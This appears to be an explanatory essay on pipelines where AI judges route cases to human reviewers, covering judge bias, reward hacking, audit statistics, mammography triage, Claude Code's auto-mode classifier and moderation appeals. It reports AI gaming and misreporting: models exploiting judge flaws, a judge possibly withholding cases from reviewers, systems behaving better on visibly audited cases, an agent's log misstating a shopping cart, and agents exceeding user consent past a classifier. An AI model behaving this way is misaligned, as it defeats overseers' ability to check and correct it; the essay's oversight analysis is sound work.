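Researchers often report that AI judges favour responses they wrote themselves. If the judge also labels training data for a model from the same family, this bias could pass from one generation of the model to the next without producing any disagreement.

A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because the answer it prefers may be the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with trusted scores for the same responses. In *UDA* (2025), the measured bias ranged from −38% to +90% across judges on one set of difficult prompts, where a negative value means that a judge underrated its own answers.

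A judge that overrates its own worse answer may be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's worse answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge rated the replacement just as highly, it wasn't favouring itself. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave the replacements. Gemma-2-9B gave its own worse answers 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave the replacements.

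Only about half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues retested remained statistically significant after this correction. This is fairly good news for routing, because a judge that can't tell two poor answers apart is likely to have low confidence, which gives the pipeline a chance to escalate the case. The remaining bias is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the judge having low confidence.

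Some of that bias seems to come from labels and style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to judge selections of plot requirements for stories. The selections all came from a shared list, so they carried no trace of anyone's writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

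A developer can remove the author's name from a response, but can't easily remove its style. *Beyond the Surface* found that a response's style and the data used in the judge's later training both affected self-preference. Using a judge from another developer may reduce this bias, but strong judges overlap, so it won't remove every preference they share.

### Groups on which the judge is confidently wrong

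Escalating uncertain cases can improve accuracy overall while making the pipeline less fair. Suppose a moderation judge has learned to treat a certain word as abusive, but one community uses the word affectionately. The judge decides 100 of that community's posts as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 30 | 30 |
| Low confidence | 30 | 10 |

Without escalation, the judge is right on 60 of the 100 posts. If the pipeline escalates the 40 low-confidence posts, the judge is right on only 30 of the 60 it keeps. Its accuracy on the posts it decides for this community therefore falls from 60% to 50%, even if its accuracy on other communities' posts rises. The people who review the 40 escalated posts see that the judge was right on 30 of them, so they have little reason to suspect a problem.

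*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in real data. The study raised the confidence threshold for models trained on five datasets in which a clue usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube on an X-ray instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition doctors may not have noticed yet.

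On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the threshold for answering was raised and the models declined more cases. The results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the models had to identify hair colour and could be misled by gender, this group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. On three other datasets, including one of toxic comments, its accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

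In the fifth dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "not" are the misleading clue. When the model declined half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a wider gap is unavoidable when one group's cases are harder. They compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong accepted predictions but spread them without regard to group. The worst-performing group did substantially better under the hypothetical model. Escalating cases based on the real models' confidence therefore favoured groups that already had high accuracy.

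The models tested were image models and small language models, much weaker than current AI judges, so the effect may differ in size for those judges. The same cause plausibly applies to them, since a judge that relies on length, dialect or a particular word will be most confident where that feature is strongest. Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps by training models to perform equally well across groups when answering every case. This requires group labels during training, so it helps only with groups the developer has thought of.

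### Training against the judge

So far, we have assumed that the judge's blind spots stay the same and don't affect which cases it receives. The second assumption fails when a developer trains a model against the judge, using its verdicts, directly or through a reward model, as the score that training raises. The model then produces more of whatever scores well, including outputs the judge wrongly scores highly.

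RLHF usually limits this with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In theory, the ideal result of such training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score $r$, then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ allows more change. Suppose a model starts with 70% good responses, which score 2, and 25% doubtful responses, which score 0 and go to a person. The remaining 5% are wrong but impressive. They score 3, and the judge confidently approves them.

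| | Good | Doubtful (escalated) | Wrong but approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Moderate training ($\beta$ = 1) | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Strong training ($\beta$ = 0.5) | 65% | 0.4% | 34% |

Moderate training improves the model in one respect, since the model now gives more good responses, but strong training leaves it worse than it was before training. The escalation rate falls in both cases, so a developer who treats fewer escalations as progress would choose the strongly trained model, which is the worst of the three, and people would review almost none of its responses.

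Real training follows a similar course. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training against an imperfect reward model first raised the score from a more trusted reward model, then lowered it. Researchers call this reward hacking when the model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking, and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that many methods based on such penalties remain vulnerable to it.

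A common defence is to guide training with the average or lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. This depends on the models having different flaws.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles did not prevent several real cases of reward hacking. An earlier, more optimistic study used artificially generated preference labels, while *Helping or Herding?* used human ones. Ensembles of separately pretrained models resisted hacking better than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in later training, but some failures were still common to every member.

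Many ensembles measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of preference labels. If all the members learned from labels that favor long answers, they will all give a long, wrong answer a high score, however many members there are.

Later methods mainly reduce the computation ensembles need or make the reward model more robust. Some ensembles share one large model and train only a separate output layer for each member. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model of its own, ensembles that give each member a small set of additional weights resist reward hacking better than this design. *UMM-RM* also warns that methods relying on a single reward model can still inherit its systematic biases. These improvements can make flaws harder to exploit, but they don't add human review of the responses that every part of the system approves.

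*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* adds that different judge models can still share the errors that training exploits. A developer might measure a low error correlation between two judges on ordinary responses, then train a model against their average score. Training favours responses that both judges score highly, so it can make their shared errors more common. The correlation measured beforehand would then be lower than the correlation on the trained model's responses.

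If the judge and its threshold haven't changed during training, a lower escalation rate on the same prompts means that the model now writes responses the judge is more confident about, not that the judge has improved. Checking those responses with a second judge that played no part in training may expose flaws peculiar to the first, but strong judges share too many errors for the second's approval to confirm that the first was right. A sufficiently capable judge might also withhold cases from people on purpose, and Jain and colleagues cite possible sabotage of the rating process as one reason not to trust AI raters fully without better human monitoring. In either case, the accepted verdicts would look confident and few cases would reach human reviewers.

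## Can random checks cover the cases the AI judge keeps?

A random audit lets people check the cases the AI judge keeps without relying on the judge's confidence. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking pipeline, the judge was wrong on about 7.6% of the sentences it kept. If the developer had randomly picked 200 of those sentences and asked trained fact-checkers to label them, they would probably have found about 15 errors. The developer could then have estimated the error rate on kept sentences at between about 4% and 12%, and the judge's accuracy on the whole set at between about 84% and 91%. Labels on the escalated sentences alone leave that overall accuracy almost undetermined.

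### A coin the system can't predict

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a copy of a blog post by Paul Christiano, describes a system that tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. The system consults a person only if the coin comes up heads, which happens with a small probability, such as 0.001%. In both cases, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

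The reviewer's answer can arrive long after the decision, so the reviewer can check the prediction but can't stop the action. But reviewers can spend hours on a choice that the machine made in seconds, and one person can oversee many machines. Christiano argues against reducing the chance of review to zero, because the system may need real answers to learn from and people who almost never review anything may forget what the job involves.

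A pipeline that routes only by confidence already has the prediction, in the form of the AI judge's verdict, but not the coin. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's posts, explains what the coin adds. Developers usually label some data, train a system and then deploy it. The data may go out of date, or contain a misleading pattern that doesn't hold in use. Christiano's remedy is to keep labelling a random subset of live cases, and to choose each one only after the system has decided it. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't treat the cases people will review differently from the others. On average, then,

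$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{reviewed}) = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{not reviewed})$$

A system that does well on the reviewed cases must therefore do well on the rest, unless the sample is unrepresentative by chance or some faults are too rare to show up in it.

This equality doesn't hold when cases are selected by the judge's confidence, because the judge's output then determines which cases people see. In the fact-checking pipeline, the judge's error rate was about five times as high on the sentences it escalated as on those it kept. If the judge started making a mistake with high confidence instead of low confidence, that mistake would move from the reviewed cases to the unreviewed ones, and reviewers would find fewer errors although the judge was making just as many.

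The equality holds only if the system cannot tell which cases will be audited. If auditors review only cases from weekday mornings, or if cases chosen for audit carry a visible tag, a system could learn to behave better on those cases. It is safest to record the verdict before randomly deciding whether to audit the case. Even then, as Christiano points out, any oversight fails if the system is disposed to cut people out of the process and has the means to do so.

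### What a clean audit proves

Suppose people audit $n$ accepted cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean audits, the error rate is therefore below about 1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many audits.

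| Audits, all without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain among a million accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If the 300 audits turn up one error, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The error rate that audits can rule out depends on how many cases people audit and hardly at all on the share of cases audited. A pipeline that accepts ten million cases needs no more audits than one that accepts 100,000, so auditing a large pipeline takes little time if the target is modest. At the rate Jain and colleagues' raters first worked, 25 sentences an hour, 300 audits take 12 hours. But ruling out an error rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 audits that find no errors. That would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

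Christiano's random checks also produce evidence slowly. At a rate of 0.001%, a system has to make about 30 million decisions before people have reviewed 300 of them. He gave that rate only as an example, and a developer who wants to measure an error rate would usually need people to review a much larger share of decisions.

### Targeting cases and still using chance

Random audits spend most of their effort on easy cases. A developer can review suspicious cases more often and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as every case has a known chance of review above zero. Each error then counts as one divided by that chance:

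$$\text{estimated errors} = \sum_{i \text{ reviewed}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the verdict on case $i$ was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that a person would review the case. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If each case has a 2.5% chance of review, people review one in 40 on average, so each error they find counts as 40 in the estimate.

Suppose a pipeline handles 10,000 cases and escalates 1,000 of them. The developer also audits 20% of the accepted cases near the threshold and 2.5% of the other accepted cases.

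| Group | Cases | Chance of review | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Accepted, near the threshold | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Accepted, high confidence | 8,000 | 2.5% | 200 | 5 | 40 | 200 |

Without weights, the audit seems to show an error rate of 8.8% (35 in 400) on accepted cases. The weighted estimate is 3.9% (350 errors in 9,000 cases). Weighting also shows that the high-confidence group probably contains more errors than the group near the threshold, although reviewers found only five of the 35 errors in the high-confidence group.

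The estimate of 200 is rough, because five errors in 200 audits are compatible with about 65 to 460 errors in the whole group. One error more or fewer in the audits would change the estimate by 40. If the chance of review were 0.1%, a single error would count as 1,000, so a very low chance of review keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it nearly useless. If the chance is zero, as in a pipeline with no audit, weighting can't make up for the cases people never see, and the selective labels problem remains unsolved.

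Cases on which the AI judges are unsure or disagree can be poor choices for extra audits. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated estimating the average human label for 10,000 items, with three AI judges and a target of auditing 20% of the items. Auditing by the judges' uncertainty did about as well as giving every item the same chance of an audit, and auditing by their disagreement did markedly worse. The best rule used earlier audits to learn which items' human labels were hardest to predict, and concentrated on those. It needed 10.4% fewer human labels than equal-chance auditing to reach the same precision, so most of the value came from auditing at random.

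Gao and colleagues' estimate is valid because the audits are random, so the judges don't need to be accurate, well calibrated or independent. When the researchers made all three judges fail together on about 8% of items, the intervals still contained the true average at least as often as they were designed to.

Developers often watch results as they come in and stop when the results look good enough, which makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval unreliable. The intervals from Gao and colleagues' method stay valid however often the developer looks. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a chosen precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

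### Correcting the judge's score

In evaluation, the developer usually wants one number, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. Human labels on a random sample can correct the judge's estimate of that number. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 400, on which the judge approves 81% and people approve 73%. The judge is too generous by 8 points, so the corrected score is 72%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference:

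$$\text{score} = \text{judge's average on all cases} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the sample}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead estimate two rates from the human labels. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge approves a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

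$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A judge that approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones would give a model with 50% accuracy a score of 60%, and a model with 90% accuracy a score of 84%. These uncorrected scores overstate the weaker model's accuracy, understate the stronger model's, and shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 24. The formula recovers both true values.

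This correction works even if the human-labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test data. However, the judge's sensitivity and specificity have to stay the same, and training a model against the judge can change them. Suppose the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, and specificity falls from 70% to 40%. A model that is right half the time then gets a raw score of 75%, and the formula, still using the old rates, also gives 75%. The developer needs new human labels to discover the change.

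Dividing by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ also magnifies random error. Lee and colleagues found that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected score better than a score from human labels alone, though stronger judges came closer. Prediction-powered inference avoids this drawback by giving the judge less weight when its scores correlate weakly with human scores. With the best weight, it is at least as precise as using human labels alone.

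### How much human labelling can a judge save?

How much judge scores reduce the number of human labels needed depends on $R^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Even with unlimited judge scores, the number falls by at most a factor of $1/(1-R^2)$. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no unbiased method can do better when the judge and people both mark each answer as right or wrong and people label a simple random sample. They also proved that $R^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

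Even an accurate judge may reduce the need for human labels only slightly. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge is right 90% of the time, so it makes 100 mistakes. If it misses 50 of the model's errors and rejects 50 correct answers, half of its 100 rejections are wrong. $R^2$ is only about 0.2, and 100 human labels are as useful as 125 would be without the judge. The best possible judge with 100 mistakes would catch every error and reject 100 correct answers, which would make 100 human labels as useful as 180.

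Dorner and colleagues measured the possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong scores, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Those models are old, but the theorem depends on the relative accuracy of judge and model, so it still applies whenever a developer tests a new model that is at least as good as the available judges. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge evaluates a weaker model.

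They also explain why a judge's high agreement with humans can't replace an audit. A judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so its uncorrected scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they are more than 30 points apart. In a multiple-choice test where the judge's own answers are the answer key, better models can even score lower. If a model correctly answers every question the judge does and some others, the judge marks those extra correct answers wrong.

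Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same mathematics into a way of planning an evaluation. Let $n^*$ be the number of human ratings needed without AI, $N$ the number of cases the AI rates, and $\pi$ the share that people also rate. The combined evaluation is equally precise if

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(1-R^2)\right]$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings alone. Adding AI ratings soon stops helping, because matching $n^*$ human ratings takes at least $n^*(1-R^2)$ human ratings, which is 60 here. With an $R^2$ of 0.1, the AI hardly helps. Matching 100 human ratings still takes 95 if the AI rates 200 cases and 92 if it rates 400. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using judges with an $R^2$ of at least 0.4, at which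 each human label is about 1.5 times as informative as it would be without the AI ratings.

Kim also considers auditing more heavily where the AI predicts people's ratings poorly. In one example, $R^2$ is 0.8 on half of 1,000 cases and 0.3 on the other half. People rate 33 cases from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, a single audit rate would require about 101 ratings. The saving was at most 12.9% in Kim's examples, similar to the gain in Gao and colleagues' simulation.

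These savings apply to estimating an average. They don't reduce the number of accepted cases that nobody has checked, or show the developer which of those cases are wrong.

### Ordinary review after the AI's flags

People can also search the unflagged cases for errors after reviewing the flagged ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. Reviewers can correct mistakes before a payment goes out, but states don't have enough staff to check everything.

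The simulation compared three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranked cases by risk, and reviewers searched the riskiest for errors. In the second, an AI read each file and flagged specific discrepancies, and reviewers checked only those. In the third, a combined approach, reviewers checked the flags first, then did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases in order of risk. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at 6% or more, AI flags alone brought 19 below the threshold, risk-based review brought 25 and the combined approach brought 26. Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, the median cost of risk-based review was about seven times that of combined review.

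AI flags alone were not enough because some errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, the AI has nothing to compare the stated income with. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect while the state was still above the threshold, and ordinary review made up the difference. But in the combined approach, reviewers checked flagged cases only for the flagged error, which was one reason the District of Columbia narrowly missed the target.

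The results depend on assumed performance, not on tests of a real AI system. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, and that 80% of its flags would be real. When reviewers checked a flag that pointed to a real error, they corrected the error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file had a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. Checking a flag also took half as long. These assumptions account for much of the savings. When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target with flags alone ranged from 14 to 27, while the combination stayed between 25 and 27.

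Reviewing cases in order of risk corrects errors, but it can't measure how many remain, because the cases at the bottom of the list may never be reviewed. SNAP relies on a separate random audit to measure them. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The simulation used the audit results both to train the risk model and to count the errors. Undisclosed jobs appear in the data only because auditors looked beyond the file the caseworker had seen.

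### Rare disasters

If people audit a random 1% of cases, a fault has to cause about 300 errors before there is a 95% chance that they have reviewed at least one of them. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, it has to cause about 300,000. These numbers are the same whether the errors accumulate over a day or a year.

Three hundred errors may do little harm if they are wrong labels in a large training set, but would be catastrophic if each one deleted a database. If an agent deletes one database by mistake, a 1% audit has a 99% chance of missing it, and a later review can't restore the data. Developers therefore need to hold such actions for approval, regardless of the audit results. People can still use random checks to test the rule that selects actions for approval, by looking for dangerous actions among those it classed as harmless.

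### Errors the reviewer can't recognise

The arithmetic for clean audits assumes that reviewers notice every error, but participants in the Microsoft study of agents' work fell far short of that. If auditors notice half of all errors, 300 clean audits put the upper bound on the true error rate at 2% instead of 1%. If they never notice a certain kind of error, no number of audits will reveal it. Kim acknowledges that her method treats human ratings as the standard and doesn't address unreliable raters.

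Reviewers' mistakes cause the opposite problem when the judge is very accurate. If the judge is wrong on 1% of accepted cases and reviewers are independently wrong on 5%, a developer who counts every disagreement as a judge error will overestimate the judge's error rate about sixfold. A better-informed second reviewer can settle the disagreements, but won't see the cases where the judge and the first reviewer made the same mistake. Finding those cases requires sending some audits straight to people with more time, skill or information, as SNAP does.

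### Changes between audits

An audit result describes the cases and the judge at the time of the audit. Gao and colleagues assume that cases and labels come from a fixed distribution, so their intervals aren't guaranteed to track a changing error rate. Suppose a pipeline accepts 1,000 cases a day and people audit 1% of them. If they find no errors in 300 days, the developer has 3,000 audits and can put the average error rate over that period below 0.1%. If the developer then replaces the judge, none of those audits applies to the new judge, and collecting even 300 new ones takes another 30 days.

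A new fault can also be hard to see in a long audit record. If the judge starts getting 5% of cases wrong, it will take six days to reach a 95% chance of auditing at least one error, and by then the judge will have made about 300. One error among more than 3,000 audits hardly changes the overall error rate, so the developer has to look at recent audits separately. It also helps to raise the audit rate after any change to the judge, the threshold or the model that produces the cases. At 10%, the first 300 audits take three days instead of 30.

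## Who decides in systems that already work this way?

An audit can show how often a pipeline is wrong, but somebody also needs the power to act on the result. Breast screening, coding agents and content moderation all divide work between AI and people, yet give those people very different powers.

### Breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The AI therefore decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

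Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. This rate is a good test of a routing rule because it can include cancers that the AI scored as low-risk and the single reader missed.

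| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial doesn't establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show that the AI-supported rate was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded.

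The increase in cancers found at screening is better established, but its benefit is harder to judge. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups of almost equal size, most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been detected within two years. Some would presumably have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, but others might never have caused harm.

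The trial also can't show how much of the result came from routing, because the radiologists had the AI's marks as well as its scores. A programme that used the scores to remove the second reader, but didn't show the first reader the marks, might do worse. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and a less experienced single reader might miss more.

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested a strategy that gives the AI more power, because no radiologist reads the scans it classes as low-risk. Those made up about two-thirds of the total. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy found 15% more cancers than standard reading and recalled nearly 15% more women. According to Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, the trial covered 31,301 women and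 compared the strategy with standard double reading of the same scans. The standard readers could therefore find cancers in scans that the AI had cleared. A programme that adopted the strategy would lose that check unless it audited the cleared scans.

In GEMINI, a UK study described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every scan without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious area marked. The AI could only add human review. This design protects the readers' independence but increases their work.

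The number of cancers found may not by itself justify keeping a person on every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, interval 0.93 to 1.04). MASAI didn't test that choice, because at least one person still read every scan. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

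### Coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for approval before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, another model makes most of these approval decisions instead of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows some actions without a check. These are actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first pass alone blocked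 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its actions.

When an action is blocked, the agent that attempted it decides whether the user hears about it. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, then either looks for a safer method or asks the user. Control returns to the user automatically only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

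Users have more say over the rules than over individual actions. They can choose which services the classifier trusts, add kinds of action to block, and make exceptions. They can also go back to approving actions themselves. Anthropic writes the default rules and the fixed instructions, including those for deciding whether the user has authorised an action.

That last judgement is the classifier's weak point. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

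Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the commands, and the testers stopped 13.6%. The right-hand column, which matters most for a hybrid pipeline, shows that people caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or about 5%. If these testers had also reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

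The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, a gap this large probably wouldn't disappear under better conditions. The comparison is with ordinary clicking, not careful review, and Anthropic advises users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

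### Content moderation

Platforms can remove posts automatically and send human reviewers the ones that users report or the software flags as doubtful. In the EU, the Digital Services Act adds another route to human review. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. The user can then complain to the platform, which can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

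In an appeal, the person affected by a decision chooses to send it for review. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) classes appeals as remedial oversight because they correct a decision after the system has made it. A radiologist can prevent a wrong result before it reaches the patient, whereas a post restored on appeal may already have missed its audience.

Appeals are also a poor measure of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 50,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 10,000 of the mistaken removals and 30,000 of the correct ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The platform could report that it reversed 25% of appealed removals or 1% of all removals, but the AI's true error rate is 5%.

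The difference arises because users decide whether to appeal. Some don't notice that a post has been removed, don't know the rules or don't think appealing is worth the trouble. If one group appeals less often, appeals will reveal fewer of the mistakes made against that group, even if the reviewers are fair. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, and a random audit would be a better basis for these than appeals. A platform that weighs errors by the customers it loses, as in *LLM Performance Predictors*, has little reason of its own to look for mistakes that nobody contests.

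### Protecting attention or setting the agenda

Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. On this view, the realistic alternative to triage is that users approve actions out of habit or don't check them at all.

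A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is a formality. They recommend measuring, among other things, how often reviewers detect planted errors. Anthropic's study included a test of this kind, and the testers did very badly.

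However, fatigue explains only part of their failure. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much chance to tire, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts might keep the refusal rate nearer to 17%, but that would still be poor protection. Reviewers would also need to understand the commands and have a reason to care about them.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect users' tastes rather than danger. Approving a plan also doesn't mean approving each step, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

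The same paper accepts that approval fatigue is real but draws a different lesson from it. It argues that agents choose how to present their work, while effective oversight requires a person to inspect the process independently. For example, in one of the Microsoft studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked an agent to add a pizza to an online cart, then tried to add garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart contained only two.

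Kasneci and Kasneci call an arrangement "fictional human oversight" if the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Their definition doesn't cover who selects the cases, but selection can have a similar effect even on a well-equipped reviewer, because whoever writes the selection rule decides which dangers the reviewer can consider. Suppose a classifier escalates only commands that delete files, and an expert judges every one correctly. If the agent does its damage by sharing confidential data, which the classifier allows, the expert has no chance to stop it.

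Manheim and Homewood use "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for examining what happened afterwards and setting the policy under which the system runs. By these definitions, approving a command is control, and Anthropic's figures suggest that triage can improve it. The objection about the agenda concerns oversight, so a high block rate doesn't answer it. Oversight depends on whether people can examine the allowed actions and change the rules.

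Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. If the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more readily for minor problems, their rate of serious harm will look lower. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the pipeline never flags. A random sample graded by people would provide better evidence.

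The two camps disagree less about remedies. Kasneci and Kasneci would also automate low-risk actions, but they want a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view and an independent check on high-risk ones. They would keep authorisation outside the model that proposes the action. Auto mode partly does this, since its classifier is separate from the agent, but the classifier is itself a language model with its own blind spots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends deliberate pauses at important points, training in recognising fatigue, and rotation of reviewers.

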